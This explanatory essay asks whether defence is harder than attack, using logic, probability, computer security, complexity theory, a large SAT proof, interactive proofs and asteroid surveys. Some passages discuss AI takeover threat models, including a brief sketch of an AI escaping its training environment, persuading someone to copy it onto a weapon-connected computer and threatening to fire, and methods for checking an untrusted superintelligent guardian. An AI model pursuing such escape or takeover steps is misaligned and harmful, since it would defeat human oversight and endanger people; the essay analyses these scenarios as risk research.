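# Finding One Threat and Ruling Out All Threats: Is Defence Harder Than Attack?

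## The claim that defence is harder than attack

People who write about security, and lately about the survival of humanity, often claim that defence is harder than attack in principle, because an attacker needs only one way to succeed, while a defender who wants to be sure has to rule out all of them. For example, someone can show that a building has an unlocked door by opening it. To show that the building has no way in at all, they have to check every door and window, think of less obvious ways in, such as a skylight or a shared wall, and then justify believing that the list is complete. Taken further, the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that even a very capable AI could never make the world safe from every catastrophe.

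### Existential and universal claims

"This building has an unlocked door" is an existential claim, which says that at least one thing of a kind exists. "This building has no way in" is a universal claim, which says something about everything of a kind, here every possible route into the building. One example proves an existential claim and one counterexample refutes a universal claim, so a single unlocked door proves the first claim and refutes the second. An example that proves an existential claim and that other people can check quickly is called a witness. The defender has no equally convenient evidence, because finding a thousand locked doors doesn't rule out an unlocked one elsewhere.

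How much a universal claim of safety rules out depends on its threat space, the set of all threats it covers. A building may be secure against a burglar with a crowbar but not against a demolition crew, so a guard who calls it secure tells us little unless he specifies which threats he means.

Ramos and Kreinovich, in *Why Cyberattacks Are Easier Than Cyberdefense* (2023), put the contrast in symbols. Let S(a, s) mean that attack a succeeds against system s. "Some attack works" is then ∃a S(a, s), and "no attack works" is ∀a ¬S(a, s). Checking a proposed attack is quick, because one can launch it and see. A defender who is still choosing the system has to find an s that defeats every a, which is ∃s ∀a ¬S(a, s), and Ramos and Kreinovich explain the attacker's advantage by that additional "for every". (Complexity theorists study a related contrast between NP and coNP, the classes of yes-or-no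 problems in which a "yes" or a "no", respectively, always has a short, quickly checkable proof.)

Their explanation rests on the common belief among computer scientists that problems with the additional quantifier are harder in general, so it doesn't establish how hard any particular system is to secure. They also start from the observation that defence is easier than attack in ordinary warfare, which they attribute to brute force mattering more there than ingenuity. But "some assault works" and "no assault works" have the same logical form on a battlefield as on a network. If defenders have the advantage in one and attackers in the other, logical form alone cannot determine who has it.

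In *The verification asymmetry*, a blog essay of April 2026, Saghir goes further and says that nobody can check the defender's universal claim. That is too strong, because some universal claims are easy to prove. "No even number above 2 is prime" covers infinitely many numbers, and the proof is simply that 2 divides all of them. Saghir's view is well supported by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. However, that remark applies to checking examples one at a time, and Saghir's essay itself mentions formal proof as another route.

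The logical asymmetry hurts the defender only if a single successful attack or event is enough to defeat the defender, an assumption called the one-success condition. Whether this condition holds for a building depends on the building's other defences. An open door gives a thief a way in, but the thief may still leave without the jewels if they are in a safe and a guard walks the corridor.

### Many tries at small odds

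Where one success is enough, repetition favours the attacker. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p. A single try then fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that 1,000 tries all fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. After 5,000 tries, that chance is above 99%. For any fixed chance of success per try above zero, however small, the chance of at least one success approaches certainty as the number of tries grows. Much of the intuition that disaster must come "sooner or later" follows this reasoning. To hold the total chance over 1,000 tries to 1%, a defender would have to reduce the chance per try to about 1 in 100,000.

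The formula holds only if the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, and if the defender neither detects the attacker nor repairs anything between tries. Changing any of these assumptions can change the answer a great deal. If the 1,000 tries are copies of one attack on one suspected flaw, they succeed or fail together, and the total chance stays at 0.1%. If the defender learns enough from each failed try to halve the chance of the next, the total stays below 0.2% even over infinitely many tries, because 0.1% + 0.05% + 0.025% and so on never adds up to more than 0.2%. If each failed try carries a 1% risk that the defender catches the attacker and stops him for good, capture is about ten times as likely as success on any given try, and the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is about 9%, even with unlimited tries. Attackers also learn, so p can rise.

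### From computer security to the survival of humanity

The claim is most common in computer security, where teachers present it as a basic lesson. In *Why Security is Hard*, Young tells students at the University of Texas that the defender must find and eliminate every exploitable vulnerability, while the attacker needs only one. Young adds that the hardest part is convincing yourself that you have thought of every attack before the attacker does, and borrows Melissa Danforth's example of a homeowner who puts alarms on the doors and upstairs windows but forgets the basement windows.

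Lecture slides from the University of Twente give a fuller version of the claim, taken from Howard and LeBlanc's manual *Writing Secure Code*. The defender must defend all points, can defend only against known attacks, must be constantly vigilant and must play by the rules, while the attacker has none of these burdens. Only the first two come from having to rule out every threat. The other two concern time and law, and a defender freed from them would still have to defend every point.

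In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrated the claim with a numerical example. He imagined a product like Windows 2000 with 1,000,000 bugs, each of which turns up on average once in 1,000,000,000 hours of testing. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can spend 1,000 hours a year on testing. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10,000,000 hours of testing a year. Paddy finds about one bug in a year. Anderson credits Brian with finding 100,000, which gives him a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, so Brian probably misses it despite doing 10,000 times as much testing. Anderson's stated inputs actually give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which strengthens his argument.

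This argument is better than the bare truism because it gives a mechanism that can fail. The mechanism requires a very large number of bugs, and different testers must find different ones. Anderson himself considered three things that might weaken the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers, which changes little. A new compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, might remove half of the serious bugs at once. Designers might also make the security-critical part small enough for testers to find all its bugs, though Anderson thought commercial pressure made this unlikely any time soon. He concluded that, as of 2001, "Attack is simply easier than defense".

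Writers have since extended the claim from computers to humanity as a whole. An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently prevents it from reaching its potential. This roughly follows the definition of existential risk in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter that also repeats the security truism. ("Existential" refers here to humanity's existence, not to existential claims in logic.) The one-success condition holds almost by definition for such an event, since humanity could not recover and do better next time.

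The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy argued that defence is harder than attack in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Roman Yampolskiy: Dangers of Superintelligent AI*. He said that someone whose account is hacked gets a new password and a new credit card, but with existential risk there is only one chance. Defenders might keep up with an increasingly capable AI for a while, but they have an infinite surface to defend and the attacker needs only one exploit. Yampolskiy was talking about people trying to control a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans in every domain. Much of his case is that such an attacker can outthink the defender. That argument doesn't apply if the superintelligence is the defender, but his point about the infinite surface still does.

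In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) consider the reverse case, in which an AI that follows its operators' intentions defends against a hostile one. They expect the defending AI to be at a disadvantage because its owners have to obey the law and a hostile AI does not. They also state a "single domain theorem": if offence can win in even one domain that is sufficient for takeover, the whole defence fails. This is true by definition, because "sufficient for takeover" already implies that the defence fails. The theorem restates the one-success condition, and its practical importance depends on whether any such domain exists. They say it is unclear how strong an AI would have to be in a single domain to take over, though they consider an extremely deadly bioweapon a plausible candidate. They conclude that the balance between offence and defence remains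 uncertain, so humanity might face an existential threat even after researchers had solved the problem of making AI do what its operators intend.

The argument in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, an essay that circulated on the forum LessWrong, does not require an attacker. Even a superintelligence has limited sensors, imperfect control over its effects and a simplified model of the world, so it cannot predict every relevant consequence of its own actions. A critic in the discussion granted that some error is nearly inevitable but denied that small errors must build up to a fatal one, since a capable system can devote resources to backups and cancel errors as they arise. Another participant cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, despite every procedure meant to prevent it, to show that control usually works but sometimes fails. Neither Boeing's record nor the general limits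 of prediction can settle whether small errors would build up to a fatal one in a system that nobody has built.

In its strong form, the claim is that no guardian, however intelligent, could rule out every existential catastrophe, because possible threats are unlimited, one successful attack is final, and there is no time limit.

### Gaynor's objection

Alex Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security* (2018), rejects the argument even in its own field. Under the truism, a system is either secure or insecure, and since every large system has some vulnerability, no large system is secure and defence is pointless. According to Gaynor, working defenders instead ask what an attack would cost, what skills it would take and how much the attacker would gain. They consider themselves successful when breaking in unnoticed costs more than the contents are worth.

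On this view, much useful defensive work never removes a vulnerability. Defenders can confine a program in a "sandbox", so that an attacker who takes it over gains little and needs another flaw to go further. They can also store passwords in scrambled form, which makes them less useful to a thief, and make known flaws harder to exploit. Finally, they can watch for intruders. In Gaynor's view, this reverses the truism, because an intruder still has to move around, find what he came for and take it out, and one mistake can give him away. If he has a four-in-five chance of staying unseen at each of five independent stages, he succeeds about one time in three. Layered defence relies on this arithmetic. Even the takeover that Otto and SammyDMartin describe as a short sequence has several steps: the AI escapes from its training environment, talks someone into copying it onto a computer connected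 to a weapon of mass destruction, fires, and threatens to fire again.

Gaynor admits the weak point, which is that defenders may misjudge their opponent. A company that prepares only for bored teenagers will believe it is secure, but it will be in trouble if Russian military intelligence attacks.

The economic half of the objection applies poorly to existential catastrophe. An attacker who wants to end the world does not weigh costs against profits, and a defender who usually wins still loses if a single defeat is final. Such attackers are rare, but they exist. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s and whose leaders had moved from predicting an apocalypse to trying to cause one. The other half of the objection, about stages, still applies. The cult's leaders had to recruit members and then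 make, transport and release their weapons. By Nielsen's account, their repeated attempts with sarin and other agents killed dozens of people, which was far short of what they wanted.

### Existence, discovery and proof

People often confuse three questions when they argue about defence: whether a threat exists, whether anyone or anything will find it or bring it about, and whether the defender can prove that it does not exist. Answering one does not always settle the others. A building may have a loose grating that no burglar finds before the building is demolished. Even if there is no way in, nobody may be able to prove it.

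*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) uses a thought experiment to show that a threat can exist without anyone knowing about it. Imagine a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would find the idea absurd. Yet a little oxygen and an intense spark could start a fire that burns in the carbon dioxide and spreads across the sands. The inhabitants are protected mainly by their ignorance of chemistry. Nielsen also points out that whether a threat exists depends on more than the laws of physics. Whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends on the immune systems of the people exposed to it, so a defender can sometimes eliminate a threat, for instance by vaccinating people.

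Discovering an attack is a separate matter, and the past can be a poor guide to it. Saghir relates that in April 2026 an AI model at Anthropic found a vulnerability that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. "Some attack works" was true all that time, but as far as anyone knows, nobody had a witness. Nielsen makes the corresponding point about "Ice-9", an imaginary form of water that would turn ordinary water into more of itself. The fact that it hasn't formed by chance does not show that it would be hard to make, because billions of years of chance have explored only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules, and a person who understood water well would not search at random. In the formula, a try by someone who knows what to look for has a different p from a try by nature.

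Failing to prove that a threat is absent does not show that it is present. Suppose a defender is 90% confident that his building has no way in, and thinks that if there is one, each attempt to break in has a 0.1% chance of finding it. Over 1,000 attempts the risk of a break-in is a tenth of 63%, or about 6%, and it never exceeds 10% however long the attempts continue. He cannot call the risk zero, but more time does not make a break-in certain. Even people with a very bleak view of AI do not ask for zero risk. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disclaims any demand for mathematical proof, calls that standard impossible to meet in real life and approves of society taking justified risks. Its complaint is about the size of the danger from superintelligence, which it describes as extreme.

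The strong claim about guardians is itself universal, since it covers every guardian that anyone could ever design. Yampolskiy, in a paper on controlling AI, quotes an earlier author's warning that a claim that something cannot be done covers every approach anyone will ever think of, and that a single counterexample can refute it. One working guardian would be such a counterexample. But checking that it works would take longer than checking that a door is open, because "this guardian excludes every catastrophe" is also a universal claim.

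## A mathematical search with a short answer and a 200-terabyte proof

For one mathematical puzzle, researchers have measured how much more work it takes to check a universal claim than an existential one. Three whole numbers a, b and c form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two sets so that neither contains a complete triple. More than two decades later, *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that such a split exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. A valid split of any longer range would include a valid split of the first 7,825 numbers, so the answer to Graham's question is no.

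The claim about 7,824 is existential, and its witness is a list showing which set each number belongs to. At one bit per number, the list takes up less than a kilobyte. A computer can check it in about a second by confirming that none of the 9,465 triples in that range lies entirely in one set. The claim about 7,825 is universal. It covers 2^7,825 possible splits, a number with 2,356 digits, and the proof that all of them fail takes up almost 200 terabytes. Checking the proof takes about 16,000 processor hours, or 58 million times as long as checking the list.

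### Dividing the search

Nobody could try 2^7,825 splits one by one, so Heule and colleagues translated the puzzle into a logical formula. Each number has a variable that is true if the number is in the first set and false if it is in the second. For each triple, the formula requires at least one number to be in the first set and at least one to be in the second. Deciding whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies such a formula is called the satisfiability problem, or SAT. Computer scientists have spent decades improving the programs that solve it, known as SAT solvers.

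The researchers then shrank the formula by dropping triples that couldn't cause a failure. If a number occurs in only one triple, it can be placed last, in whichever set splits that triple. Repeating this step left 3,745 numbers and 7,336 triples. Because the two sets are interchangeable, the researchers also fixed 2,520, the number that occurs most often, in the first set, which halved the work.

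The remaining work was to check a very large number of cases. If 3 and 4 are both in the first set, 5 has to go in the second, which may in turn decide where other numbers go. A case is finished when some number can't go in either set. The researchers' program divided the puzzle into exactly 1,000,000 cases, each fixing the places of 12 to 49 numbers. It then divided each of these again, producing billions of smaller cases in total, and a solver worked through them, reusing results from one case in others. The job took about two days on 800 processors, or 35,000 processor hours.

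The solver also wrote down a refutation of each of the million cases, so that a separate program could check the result and nobody had to trust the solver. The proof also has to show that the cases together cover every possible split, which corresponds to showing that a list of a building's doors and windows is complete. Here a solver could prove that too, because every candidate is a list of the same length with two options per entry. Someone still has to confirm that the formula describes the puzzle, but the program that writes the formula is only 19 lines long, so a person can check it by hand.

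Even after compression the proof took up 14 terabytes, too much to share conveniently, so the researchers published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they divided the cases. Anyone can regenerate the full proof from it in about 13,000 processor hours and then check it.

The computing time depended heavily on the method. The researchers estimated that the job would take 300,000 processor hours with the solver's usual rule for choosing which number to place next, and tuning the rule to this puzzle cut that by almost nine-tenths. A much shorter proof may also exist. In every valid split of the first 7,824 numbers, the set containing 2,520 also contains 5,180 and 5,865, and the other set contains 625 and 7,800. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², 7,825 can't go in either set. Anyone can check that last step with a calculator, but no short argument is known for why those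 four numbers must be where they are. Such an argument hasn't been ruled out, and Heule and colleagues leave open whether a proof that humans can read exists.

### P, NP and coNP

Complexity classes describe how the computing resources needed to answer a family of questions grow with the size of the question, so they don't apply to a single puzzle with a fixed answer. One suitable family comes from asking, for any list of triples, Pythagorean or not, whether the numbers on it can be split into two sets so that no listed triple lies entirely in one set.

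P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. A computer must also be able to check the short proofs of a "yes" in NP and of a "no" in coNP in polynomial time. The puzzle with triples is in NP because a valid split is such a proof of a "yes". Nobody knows whether the puzzle is also in coNP, which would require every list without a valid split to have a short proof that none exists.

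The puzzle becomes easy if the list contains pairs instead of triples. You can put one number in the first set, its partners in the second, their partners in the first, and so on, starting again with any numbers not yet reached. Either this places every number successfully, or two partners end up in the same set. In the second case, a ring with an odd number of members, such as the pairs 1–2, 2–3 and 3–1, is a short proof that no split works. The claim that no split exists is still universal, but it is as easy to prove as the claim that one does.

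Every problem in P is in both NP and coNP, because one can check a "yes" or a "no" by solving the problem again. With triples, the general puzzle is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP) and that some problems in NP have no short proofs for "no" (NP ≠ coNP).

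### Testing the argument from complexity

These classes make it possible to test Ramos and Kreinovich's explanation of the attacker's advantage. If one can check an attack by launching it, finding one is a problem in NP. Designing a defence, which has the form "there is an s such that for all a", belongs to a class called Σ2P, which contains all of NP. (The 2 counts the alternating layers of "there is" and "for all".)

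Membership in Σ2P doesn't show that defence is harder, because it only puts an upper limit on a problem's difficulty. Σ2P also contains every problem in P. "There is a number s such that for all numbers a, a + s = a" has the same form as the defender's problem, and the answer is s = 0. Similarly, a computer that is switched off and locked away defeats every attack over the network. Real defence is difficult because the system must also be useful, which the formula doesn't require. To show that defence is hard, Ramos and Kreinovich would have to show that one can translate every problem in Σ2P into a problem of designing a defence, which they don't attempt.

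The attacker's problem may be hard too. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. Suppose Meta wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Defenders use this kind of difficulty deliberately. Basu and Sabin's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) explains that much of modern encryption depends on certain mathematical problems being extremely hard to solve. A thief can quickly check whether a key works, but that doesn't help him find the right one.

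For a fixed system, "some attack works" and "no attack works" are opposite answers to the same question. Suppose a program always determines correctly, within an hour, whether an attack exists. A "no" then lets the defender rule out every attack within the same hour that an attacker would need to learn that one exists. The difference between NP and coNP therefore concerns short proofs, not search time. After a "yes", the program can output the attack, which convinces anyone, but after a "no" it may have only a record of its search, and people who don't trust the program have to check that record or repeat the work.

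Even with this objection, the attacker keeps some advantage. He can stop at the first success, while a search that finds nothing has to run to the end. He can also use a program that finds some attacks and misses others, but a defender can't be certain that no attack exists just because that program finds none. These advantages come from luck and incomplete methods, and they vary from case to case.

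Complexity classes also describe the worst case, and real problems are often easier. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow recalls a 1979 textbook cartoon in which an employee excuses his failure to solve an NP-complete problem by saying that famous computer scientists had all failed too. Fortnow thinks NP-completeness is now a reason to try other approaches, because good tools exist for many practical instances of satisfiability and of planning the shortest tour through a list of cities. Heule and colleagues' tuned solver exploited the structure of one puzzle. A defender can go further and build a system whose structure makes proof easier. Some programmers do this, even though no procedure can settle every question about every possible program.

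For existential catastrophes, the argument's weakest assumption is that one can launch the attack and see whether it works. Nobody can rehearse the end of humanity the way a burglar can practise at home on the same model of lock. If someone proposes a pathogen that would kill everyone, no quick test confirms that it would, so the proposal isn't a witness in the sense that NP requires. This hinders both sides, since the attacker has to rely on an untested plan and the defender can't test a defence against the full event.

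Heule and colleagues could prove that their million cases covered every split because they had an exact description of what a split is. Nobody has a comparable description of every possible catastrophe for a defender to work from, and a faster computer wouldn't supply one.

### Convincing a weak checker

Around 1990, computer scientists found that a checker with little computing power can become almost certain of a universal claim without reading a long proof. The checker questions a far more powerful prover, who may be lying, and needs random numbers and the chance to ask follow-up questions. The central technique is called the sum-check protocol.

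Suppose an alarm has two switches, x and y, each set to 0 or 1, and an intruder can get in only when both are at 1. The product x·y is 1 for a setting that lets him in and 0 for any other, so adding x·y over all four settings counts the ways in. The total is 1, but a dishonest prover claims it is 0. To expose the lie, the checker evaluates x·y at numbers other than 0 and 1. These numbers don't correspond to switch settings, but the arithmetic still has to be consistent. Both parties keep only the remainder after dividing by the prime number 101, and the checker accepts only formulas whose graph is a straight line.

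1. The checker asks the prover to add up x·y over both values of y and leave x open. The true answer is x·0 + x·1 = x. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 1, which would contradict the claimed total of 0, so the prover has to send a false formula. Suppose he sends the constant 0.
2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 37. The prover's formula gives 0 there, while the true one gives 37. The prover now has to defend the false claim that 37·0 + 37·1 = 0.
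3. The checker asks for the formula in y when x = 37. The true answer, 37y, would again give the prover away, so he sends another false formula, say 0.
4. The checker picks a random value for y, say 58, and calculates x·y without help. 37 × 58 is 2,146, which leaves a remainder of 25. The prover's formula gives 0, so the checker rejects the claim.

A lying prover goes undetected only if the checker happens to pick a number at which a false formula agrees with the true one. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so the chance is at most 1 in 101 per round, or about 2% over both rounds. A much larger prime makes the chance negligible. An honest prover who says the total is 1 sends x and then 37y, and passes every test. If the total were 0, he could prove that in the same way.

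With only two switches, trying all four settings would be quicker. One hundred switches have about 10^30 settings, but the checker needs only 100 rounds and one calculation at the end. Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan used this approach to show that interactive proofs exist for every problem in coNP and Σ2P. Adi Shamir then extended the result to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists write this as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for "interactive proofs". Fortnow mentions the result in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

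People could use this protocol to check a guardian much more intelligent than its creators if its claim of safety took the form of a precise formula with no solutions. They could question the guardian and reject a false claim with near certainty, without having to trust it or match its intelligence. But they would still have to write a formula that covered every threat, and the protocol can't show whether they left one out.

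The prover can also have too much work to do. In the standard protocol, he has to add up the formula over all settings, and the Pythagorean puzzle has 2^3,745 of them even after the simplifications. Solving the puzzle in two days and producing a 200-terabyte proof took far less computation.

### The state of the mathematics in December 2026

P versus NP and NP versus coNP both remain open. A proof that NP and coNP differ would also prove P ≠ NP, because a "no" is as easy to check as a "yes" for every problem in P. Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026 that he believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

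Experts disagree about how long this will last. P ≠ NP is itself a universal claim, that no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-complete problem. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026), Fortnow stressed that a proof has to exclude infinitely many algorithms, including strange ones that don't search at all. One reader replied that a simple, classic proof also excludes infinitely many algorithms, by showing that none can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. Another answered that it is easier to exclude all algorithms than to exclude only the fast ones. The first reader is right that one argument can cover infinitely many cases, as it does for the even numbers above 2, but that doesn't show whether such an argument exists for P ≠ NP.

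Recent results show that claims of this kind can be settled quickly. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The result concerns two ways of calculating a number from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the determinant has a well-known shortcut. The new theorem shows that the permanent has no such shortcut for calculations built from additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations for the permanent of a table with n rows, which grows faster than any fixed power of n, while the best known method takes about 2^n.

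The theorem doesn't settle P versus NP, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), calls it a major step but says it provides no technique for handling the full power of computation. Scott Aaronson, also a complexity theorist, had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after an earlier surprise, and the theorem raised it to 96%. A day later OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables grows essentially as n^(9/4) and that no method can do better. Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected a lower bound of that kind to be much easier than P ≠ NP, and that he now feels a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

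The earlier surprise was the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, from which researchers had derived many other hardness results. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability with three variables per condition, must grow as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above zero. Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI published an algorithm in October 2026 whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, and that Anthropic followed with its own paper.

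Two more assumptions were disproved the same month. 3SUM asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero, and computer scientists widely believed that no method could solve it in n^c steps with c below 2. They believed the same about an exponent of 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) built on a proof by an internal Anthropic model to lower the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995.

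The evidence for such assumptions had been thin. In a note published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), but written about two years earlier, Gasarch said he believed the 3SUM conjecture because many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, and because it was his opinion. He had a better reason for believing P ≠ NP, since a fast algorithm for satisfiability would solve every problem in NP, but he acknowledged that this wasn't a proof either. In 2016, Fortnow had written in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove assumptions such as the strong exponential-time hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture soon. Ten years later the first turned out to be false, and OpenAI proved the second.

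Anyone who argues that the hardness of a problem stops attackers from breaking a code, or defenders from verifying a system, should therefore say which assumption the argument depends on. But refuting an assumption may make little practical difference. For a list of a billion numbers, reducing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new satisfiability algorithm will ever beat ordinary solvers in practice.

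Even an answer to P versus NP might not change much for attackers and defenders. If P = NP, every problem in Σ2P would also be in P, and Ramos and Kreinovich's contrast would disappear, but the algorithms might be too slow to use. If P ≠ NP, solvers could still work well on the cases that matter.

### Counterexamples and proofs

In two counts of AI results in mathematics, about a fifth were counterexamples. If universal claims were always harder to establish than existential ones, one might expect most to be counterexamples, since a single counterexample refutes a conjecture. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results humans had obtained over the previous decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced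 math*, found that 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's release of October 2026, or 21%, were counterexamples.

These shares count against the idea that AI is good at finding exceptions and poor at ruling them out. But they don't measure how hard the two kinds of task are. Mathematicians mostly conjecture things they have good reason to believe, so there may be fewer counterexamples to find.

One reason is that a proof is itself something to search for. "This theorem has a proof of at most a million lines" is an existential claim, and the proof is its witness. Software can quickly check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. A defender looking for a proof therefore needs only one success, as an attacker does, provided a proof of manageable length exists. The search often fails. OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, and its failure on the others doesn't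 show that those conjectures are false or that they have no proof.

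## Near-Earth asteroids: ruling out a natural threat by searching for it

Nobody can prove from the laws of physics alone that no large asteroid will hit the Earth this century. Astronomers can, however, find the asteroids, calculate where each one is going and estimate how many they have missed. According to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), surveys had found 874 near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 kilometre, and an estimated 50 remained. Completeness, the share of a population that surveys have found, was therefore about 95% for this size. (A near-Earth asteroid is one whose orbit takes it within 1.3 times the Earth's average distance from the Sun.)

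Searching works unusually well for near-Earth asteroids because their number is finite, so a survey can eventually find them all. Astronomers can also calculate a well-observed asteroid's orbit decades ahead, so they don't have to watch it constantly. Larger asteroids usually reflect more light, so surveys tend to find the most dangerous ones first. Asteroids also don't change course to avoid detection, whereas a burglar who learns that guards check the windows can enter through the roof.

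In this case, repeated tries help the defender, as they would help a burglar. If each pass over the sky has a 10% chance of detecting a particular asteroid, 44 independent passes have about a 99% chance of detecting it. But some asteroids are so dark, so distant or so often close to the Sun in the sky that the chance per pass is near zero, and repeating the same search does little to find them. These asteroids are also the main reason it is hard to tell how complete a search is.

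### Two search goals

In the early 1990s astronomers proposed Spaceguard, a search meant to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 kilometre. *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, Mainzer and colleagues, 2023) reports that these asteroids posed about 90% of the impact risk and that surveys reached the goal around 2010. Most of the remaining risk came from asteroids larger than 140 metres, which can devastate a region. In 2005 the US Congress directed NASA to find 90% of those by 2020.

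NASA missed that deadline by a wide margin. According to a Rubin Observatory fact sheet (2021), the National Academy of Sciences had called the date unrealistic in 2010, because the government hadn't yet funded the survey and new equipment would take years to build. By the end of 2022, surveys had found only about 38% of the asteroids in this class. Grav and colleagues calculated that existing telescopes would need more than 30 years to reach 90% at their current pace, and considerably longer if discoveries slowed as the easiest objects to find ran out.

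Discoveries of the largest asteroids had already slowed in this way. Surveys found more than 45 a year for eight years from the late 1990s, but only 19 in 2011 and 4 in 2022, a period when annual discoveries of near-Earth asteroids of all sizes more than tripled. When a growing search finds fewer and fewer objects of one size, there can be few left that are easy to find, but the decline doesn't show how many are left that are hard to find.

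### Estimating how many are missing

Astronomers have no complete list of asteroids to compare their catalogue with, so they have to estimate the total. One way is to count re-detections, which also works for fish in a lake or bugs in a program.

Suppose the catalogue contains 900 asteroids of a certain size. A new survey scans the sky without consulting the catalogue and finds 100 asteroids of that size, 90 of which are already in the catalogue. If those 100 are a fair sample, the catalogue contains about 90% of all such asteroids. The total is then about 900 / 0.9 = 1,000, and about 100 are missing. With a sample of 100, chance alone means the true completeness could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%.

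A larger sample reduces that uncertainty but doesn't make the sample representative. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 asteroids, 800 are easy to see and 200 are hard. Past surveys have found 760 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones, so the catalogue is 78% complete. A new survey of the same kind detects 400 easy asteroids, 380 of them already in the catalogue, and 10 hard ones, 1 of them already in the catalogue. Since 381 of the 410 were already known, the catalogue appears to be 93% complete. This estimate is too high because the new survey also misses most of the asteroids that the old surveys missed.

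To correct for this, astronomers simulate the surveys, including what they can't see. Grav and colleagues did so with their Known Object Model:

1. They created an artificial population with about 25,000 asteroids larger than 140 metres. They based the orbits on those of known, brighter asteroids, and the sizes and reflectivities on measurements by NEOWISE, an infrared space telescope.
2. They moved the asteroids along their orbits in steps of 30 days and calculated where each one would appear in the sky and how bright it would be. An asteroid that was inside the search area and bright enough had a certain chance of discovery, which was 90% for the years from 2014.
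3. They adjusted the sensitivity, the search area and the chance of discovery for each period until the simulated discoveries roughly matched the real ones.
4. They counted how many of the artificial asteroids the simulated surveys had found by the end of 2022.

The result was 38.3% for asteroids larger than 140 metres and 88% for those larger than 1 kilometre. Earlier studies had put the second figure above 90%. Grav and colleagues attribute most of the difference to specialised surveys left out of their model, such as NEOWISE, which alone discovered at least 55 asteroids larger than 1 kilometre.

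Their figures can also be used to estimate the error in a plain re-detection count. In the model, surveys have already found about 9,750 of the asteroids larger than 140 metres. NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that NASA is building, would detect 66% of the whole class, or about 16,500, including 77% of the known ones, or about 7,500. Someone who divided 7,500 by 16,500 would conclude that the catalogue was 45% complete instead of 38%, and would underestimate the total by more than 3,000 asteroids. The error arises because NEO Surveyor and existing surveys tend to miss some of the same objects, even though NEO Surveyor detects heat and most existing surveys detect reflected sunlight.

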